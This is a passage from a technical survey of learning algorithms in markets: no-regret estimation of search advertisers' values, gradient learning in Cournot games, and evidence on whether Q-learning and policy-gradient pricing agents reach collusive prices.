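Hartline reports plenty of evidence that real advertisers who bid constantly in search auctions are not in equilibrium. Their bids move in cycles and look like the output of algorithms. Standard methods for estimating what advertisers are willing to pay assume equilibrium, so they can give wrong estimates here.

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos proposed an alternative in 2015, which assumes only that a bidder has a fixed value and low external regret. The analyst knows neither number but can calculate what any other fixed bid would have won and cost. For example, suppose an advertiser won 40 per cent of its auctions and paid an average of 0.20 per auction, counting the ones it lost. Two alternatives limit what its value v and its regret per auction could have been:

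| Bid | Share won | Average cost | Regret is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 40% | 0.20 | |
| A higher fixed bid | 60% | 0.32 | 0.2v − 0.12 |
| A lower fixed bid | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 − 0.2v |

The two limits meet at a value of 0.70 and a regret of 0.02. No fixed value is consistent with a lower regret, so this advertiser did not bid as well as it could have. If the analyst assumes that regret was at most 0.04, the value must lie between 0.60 and 0.80. Analysts who want a single estimate often choose the value with the lowest regret, here 0.70.

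According to Deng and colleagues, the 2015 study found that bidding on Microsoft's search engine Bing was consistent with no-regret learning. Hartline also describes later tests of the approach. Nisan and Noti (2017) applied a version of it to experiments with human bidders and predicted the bidders' values better than classical models did. Noti and Syrgkanis (2021) found that in advertising auctions the approach predicted bidders' responses to changed conditions, such as a change in supply, better than standard methods did.

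Low regret doesn't identify the algorithm, however. Gradient ascent, multiplicative weights and a person who settled on a good bid years ago can all produce it. A high regret estimate is ambiguous too, because an advertiser whose value changes during the week may appear to have regret when it has none. Cycles could come from learning, daily budgets or regular changes in traffic.

The semicoarse conditions offer a slightly sharper test. If an advertiser's value is known and its bids keep violating these conditions over a long period, it is probably not using gradient ascent with suitable steps. But an advertiser that passes the test may not be using gradient ascent either, since a learner with no swap regret also passes. The advertiser's response to a sudden price change would be more informative, since gradient learners can react much sooner than mean-based ones.

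## Competing sellers: convergence to competitive or to higher prices

In the first-price auctions of the previous section, bidders who always made identical bids could keep the price at about a quarter of the item's value. Sellers who compete for passive buyers might instead keep prices high, so we need to know what price their learning settles at as well as whether it settles. Researchers compare that price with the competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium price of a single round and is often above cost, and with the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit.

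### Two firms that choose quantities

In a Cournot market, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price depends on total output. Suppose two firms produce q₁ and q₂ at no cost and the price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1 earns q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂), so its gradient step is

q₁ ← q₁ + h(1 − 2q₁ − q₂),

and firm 2's is the same with the roles swapped. Both gradients are zero when each firm produces 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9. If each produced only 1/4, the price would be 1/2 and each would earn 1/8. But each gradient there is 1/4, so both firms expand.

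The game Jacobian has rows (−2, −1) and (−1, −2), with eigenvalues −3 and −1. Each gradient step of size h multiplies the distance of total output from equilibrium by 1 − 3h. If h is between 1/3 and 2/3, total output swings above and below equilibrium by shrinking amounts. If h is above 2/3, the swings grow. With h = 0.7 and a start at 0.3 each, both firms produce just over 1/2 after 17 steps, and the price falls to zero. Neither firm would earn anything by producing slightly less, so both gradients are zero and the firms stay there.

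With n firms, each produces 1/(n + 1) in equilibrium, and the price is also 1/(n + 1). Learning converges only if the step size is below 2/(n + 1). Adding firms therefore brings the price closer to cost but requires smaller steps.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games* (Shi and Zhang, 2020) proves a more general result for firms that explore. Each firm draws its quantity from a distribution, such as a normal distribution, and adjusts only the mean. The proof assumes that the price falls with total output at a constant or increasing rate until it reaches zero, and that costs rise at a constant or increasing rate. It also assumes that the distribution has a single peak at its mean and an unlimited range. Under these assumptions, the means converge exponentially fast to a unique equilibrium from any starting point if the price is linear in output or there are only two firms.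 The firms may differ in their costs and in how widely they explore.

If the price is linear, the game is strictly monotone. With two firms and a curved price it may not be, but a firm's own quantity always affects its gradient more than its rival's quantity does. The eigenvalues therefore have negative real parts, which alone would show convergence only from nearby starts. Because a firm's own quantity has the larger effect everywhere, the larger of the two firms' distances from equilibrium shrinks from any start. The proofs treat learning as continuous in time, so real firms still face a limit on step size. However, they cannot get stuck at a price of zero, because exploration has unlimited range and some draws always leave the price positive.

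In simulations with three firms and unit costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the means settled at the equilibrium quantities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Three firms facing a quadratic price also converged, although the theorem does not cover that case.

These firms have no memory of past prices, so they cannot reward or punish each other. A seller that observes past prices can base its own price on them, and the repeated game then has many more equilibria, including some with high prices.

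### Q-learning and punishment

Most research on this possibility has used Q-learning instead of policy gradient. The usual starting point is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). Each of their two sellers chose from 15 prices and kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given both sellers' prices in the previous round. After each round, the seller moved one entry towards the profit it had just earned plus 0.95 times its highest estimate for the next round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but occasionally chose one at random, which it did less often over time.

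The two products differed slightly, so the cheaper seller did not take every buyer. With a unit cost of 1, the Nash price is 1.473 and gives each seller a profit of 0.223, while the monopoly price is 1.925 and gives each a profit of 0.337. Sellers without memory who follow exact direct gradients converge to the Nash price from nearby starts, because the eigenvalues at that price are negative (about −1.1 and −2.7). The profit gain measures a seller's profit on a scale where 0 is the Nash profit and 1 is the monopoly profit. The Q-learners reached a profit gain of about 0.85.

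Calvano and colleagues concluded that the sellers had learned to punish price cuts. They tested for this by switching off learning and forcing one seller to cut its price for one round. The rival cut its price too, and then both prices gradually returned to their old level. Such punishment can make a price cut unprofitable. At the monopoly price, a seller that cuts to its best one-round reply, about 1.66, earns 0.412 instead of 0.337. But if both sellers then charge the Nash price for even one round, the seller that cut loses 0.114, which is more than it gained.

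Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated this test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners and added several controls.

| Test with learning switched off | Result |
|---|---|
| One seller cuts its price for one round | The rival cuts too in 1,013 pairs, and the cut doesn't pay in 946 |
| One seller raises its price to the monopoly level for one round | The rival cuts its price in 960 pairs |
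| One seller switches to its best long-run strategy against the rival | Its discounted profit rises by 17.5% on average |
| Sellers from different pairs meet | The average price falls from 1.78 to 1.53 |

The response to a price rise doesn't rule out punishment, since a strategy could punish any departure from the usual prices. The third row is stronger evidence against the punishment account. A single cut followed by a return to the old strategy is unprofitable, but a seller that plans several rounds ahead can profit at its rival's expense. In nine out of ten pairs, the two strategies also led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched the sellers with an opponent that cooperates until undercut and then punishes forever, 77 per cent of the sellers undercut it within four rounds.

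Some of the rival's price cut may also be ordinary competition. The best one-round reply to a price of 1.93 is about 1.66, and the best reply to 1.66 is about 1.56. A seller that always makes the best reply to the last price it saw therefore charges less after a cut, without threatening anyone. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, subtract this effect from the rival's response. In three of their four settings with visible prices, the effect explained between a third and a half of the response when the rival could detect the cut. In the fourth, it was larger than the whole response.

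### Correlated exploration and incomplete learning

Sellers that can't see each other's prices can't punish a price cut, but their prices may still be high. Arslan and colleagues had four sellers learn in pairs, using small Q-learning tables. Some sellers kept the same partner, while others changed partners repeatedly. When rival prices were hidden, sellers with permanent partners had an average profit gain of 0.53, compared with 0.23 for those that changed partners.

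One explanation is that partners' estimates rise together. When one seller happens to try a high price, the other earns more at whatever price it is charging, so it raises its estimate for that price. Arslan and colleagues found some support for this, since partners developed more similar tables than sellers who changed partners. But in a larger set of runs with hidden prices, about half of the similarity also appeared between sellers who had never competed with each other.

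For policy gradient, we can calculate the effect of correlated exploration exactly. In the two-firm quantity market, let both firms explore with the same spread around their means q₁ and q₂, and let ρ be the correlation between their draws. When firm 1 tries a larger quantity, firm 2 tends to do so too, which lowers the price further. As long as the price stays positive, firm 1's score-function estimate averages

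1 − 2q₁ − q₂ − ρq₁,

so the firms settle at 1/(3 + ρ) each. Independent exploration gives the Nash quantity of 1/3, and perfectly correlated exploration gives the monopoly quantity of 1/4. A correlation of 0.5 raises the price from 0.33 to 0.43. Sellers who use the same software and run their experiments at the same times could plausibly have such a correlation.

Correlation can also arise without shared experiments. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers who repeatedly fit a demand model to past data and choose the best price under that model. Even when they explore independently, the learning process itself correlates their prices, which end up above the Nash level. The paper cites two other 2026 studies in which independent experiments lead to Nash prices and higher prices require correlated experiments or imitation.

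The third account is that the sellers stopped learning too early. As exploration fades, a Q-learner rarely tries prices far from its usual ones, so it never discovers the profitable deviations that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated. When they trained five pairs until the strategies had been stable for a long time, the average gain from the best deviation fell from 17.5 to 10.4 per cent. In the experiment of Arslan and colleagues, sellers with hidden prices and permanent partners could usually have gained immediately from a price cut, and their rivals would not have responded.

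The three explanations can all be partly true, and a forced price cut can distinguish them only when combined with other tests. If punishment supports high prices, the rival must respond to the cut and no deviation can be profitable. If the sellers have not finished learning, some deviation is profitable. Detecting correlated exploration requires changing how the sellers learn, for example by making their experiments independent or giving them new partners.

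### The case for competitive policy gradients

The Cournot theorem suggests that policy-gradient sellers who explore independently will compete. Höhener and Bichler's results for price competition with private costs also suggest this, but only for firms that share one strategy. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) tests independent learners, comparing tabular Q-learning with deep Q-networks (DQN), which replace the table with a neural network, and with the policy-gradient method PPO.

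In each run, two sellers used the same algorithm, chose from 15 prices and saw both prices from the previous round. The first market was the one used by Calvano and colleagues. In the second, the cheaper seller served the whole market, demand was 1 − p and there were no costs. In the third, neither seller could serve more than 0.6 units. Q-learning ran for a million rounds and the other methods for 100,000. The table gives approximate profit gains over the last 10,000 rounds, from 20 runs each.

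| Market | Nash price | Monopoly price | Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar products | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical products | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

PPO looks even more competitive once we allow for the price grid. The lowest positive price on a 15-point grid from 0 to 1 is 1/14. With identical products, both sellers charging 1/14 is an equilibrium, which gives a profit gain of 0.27. With limited capacity, both charging 2/14 is also an equilibrium, which gives 0.49. The gains of about 0.3 for DQN and PPO are therefore no sign of collusion.

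Deng and colleagues also varied the information given to the sellers. Q-learners given only their own price from the last one or two rounds ended near the Nash price, unlike the permanent partners in Arslan and colleagues' experiment. DQN and PPO behaved much the same whether or not they were given their rival's prices. When PPO faced a Q-learner that had stopped learning and charged about 1.75, it settled at about 1.6, close to its best one-round reply of 1.59. This shows that PPO can exploit a fixed rival, but it doesn't show what happens when both sellers learn.

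Arslan and colleagues compared the learning rules more directly by training sellers with plain policy gradient on the same kind of table as the Q-learners, under 18 sets of conditions. The sellers colluded in none of the 265 final tests. Their definition of collusion required a profit gain above 0.6, similar profits for both sellers, and a punishment pattern after a forced price cut. Sellers trained with the Q-learning update did collude by this definition. A small language model that set prices and learned by policy gradient had profit gains of only 0.11 to 0.18.

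Policy gradient may stay in a high-price equilibrium even if it has trouble finding one. When Arslan and colleagues started gradient learners in a collusive equilibrium, only the ones with nearly deterministic strategies stayed there. The language model, playing against itself, left the equilibrium within 250 rounds.

### The evidence against

Other experiments with PPO ended with high prices. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024), in *By Fair Means or Foul*, trained three or five sellers with PPO or DQN for 10,000 episodes of 365 rounds. The sellers raised or lowered their last price by one of a few fixed amounts. Their average prices ended above the stated monopoly price of 1.50, compared with a competitive benchmark of 1.01. Hiding rivals' prices made no significant difference.

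However, the benchmark of 1.01 applies only when every buyer chooses the cheapest seller. In one version of the market, each seller's share of sales was proportional to 2 minus its price. With the paper's profit formula and a unit cost of 1, the Nash price in that version is 1.60 for three sellers and 1.56 for five, so a price above 1.50 can be competitive. The high prices are harder to explain when the cheapest seller takes the whole market.

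*Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also reports mixed results for PPO. With limited capacity, all the deep learning methods tested ended at high prices. Outcomes varied with similar products, and one version of PPO reached both competitive and high prices with identical products.

The results for PPO conflict most sharply in the market of Calvano and colleagues. Deng and colleagues found a profit gain near zero there, but *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports a gain of more than 0.8 after about 5,000 rounds. Frick's sellers could choose any price in a range, while those of Deng and colleagues chose from a grid and learned for twenty times as long. Either difference might explain the conflict, but no one has tested them separately. Frick also found that the PPO sellers charged high prices whatever their rival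 did. They did not punish undercutting, so an opponent could have exploited them by charging less.

Frick's main experiments use soft actor-critic, a policy-gradient method with two networks. The critic estimates the long-run profit from each price, and the actor moves towards prices with higher estimates while receiving a bonus for randomness. In each of 100 separate runs, two sellers learned for 50,000 rounds, seeing both prices from the previous round. The profit gain averaged about 0.3 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.6.

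An average profit gain of 0.3 is weak evidence of coordination, because two sellers who price at random in this market have a profit gain of about 0.4. When the cheaper of two identical products takes the whole market, random pricing gives a profit gain of about 0.67, which is higher than the Q-learners' gain there. A positive profit gain can therefore mean that the sellers have learned very little.

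Forced price cuts give stronger evidence. With learning switched off, Frick made each seller in turn cut its price to the best one-round reply. The cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of these tests. The rival then typically lowered its price for one round, after which both sellers gradually raised their prices again. Of these unprofitable cuts, 83 per cent remained unprofitable when the seller repeated them for five rounds. When a cut was profitable, the gain over 100 rounds was usually only a few thousandths or hundredths of a per cent.

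A seller can also pass this test without colluding, because a one-round price cut is unprofitable at the Nash price too. After 10,000 rounds, when Frick's sellers were still pricing close to Nash, 41 per cent of the cuts were already unprofitable. The later result suggests punishment only because prices had risen and the rivals visibly responded. Frick did not calculate the best long-run deviation, the test that most Q-learners failed.

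Changing the algorithm's settings mainly affected how often a forced price cut was profitable. High profits and punishment still appeared in some runs. With three sellers, the average profit gain fell to about 0.25 and the share of runs passing the test fell to 30 per cent. Soft actor-critic learned much faster than the Q-learners, which needed about a million rounds, but even 50,000 rounds would take almost six years if sellers changed prices once an hour.
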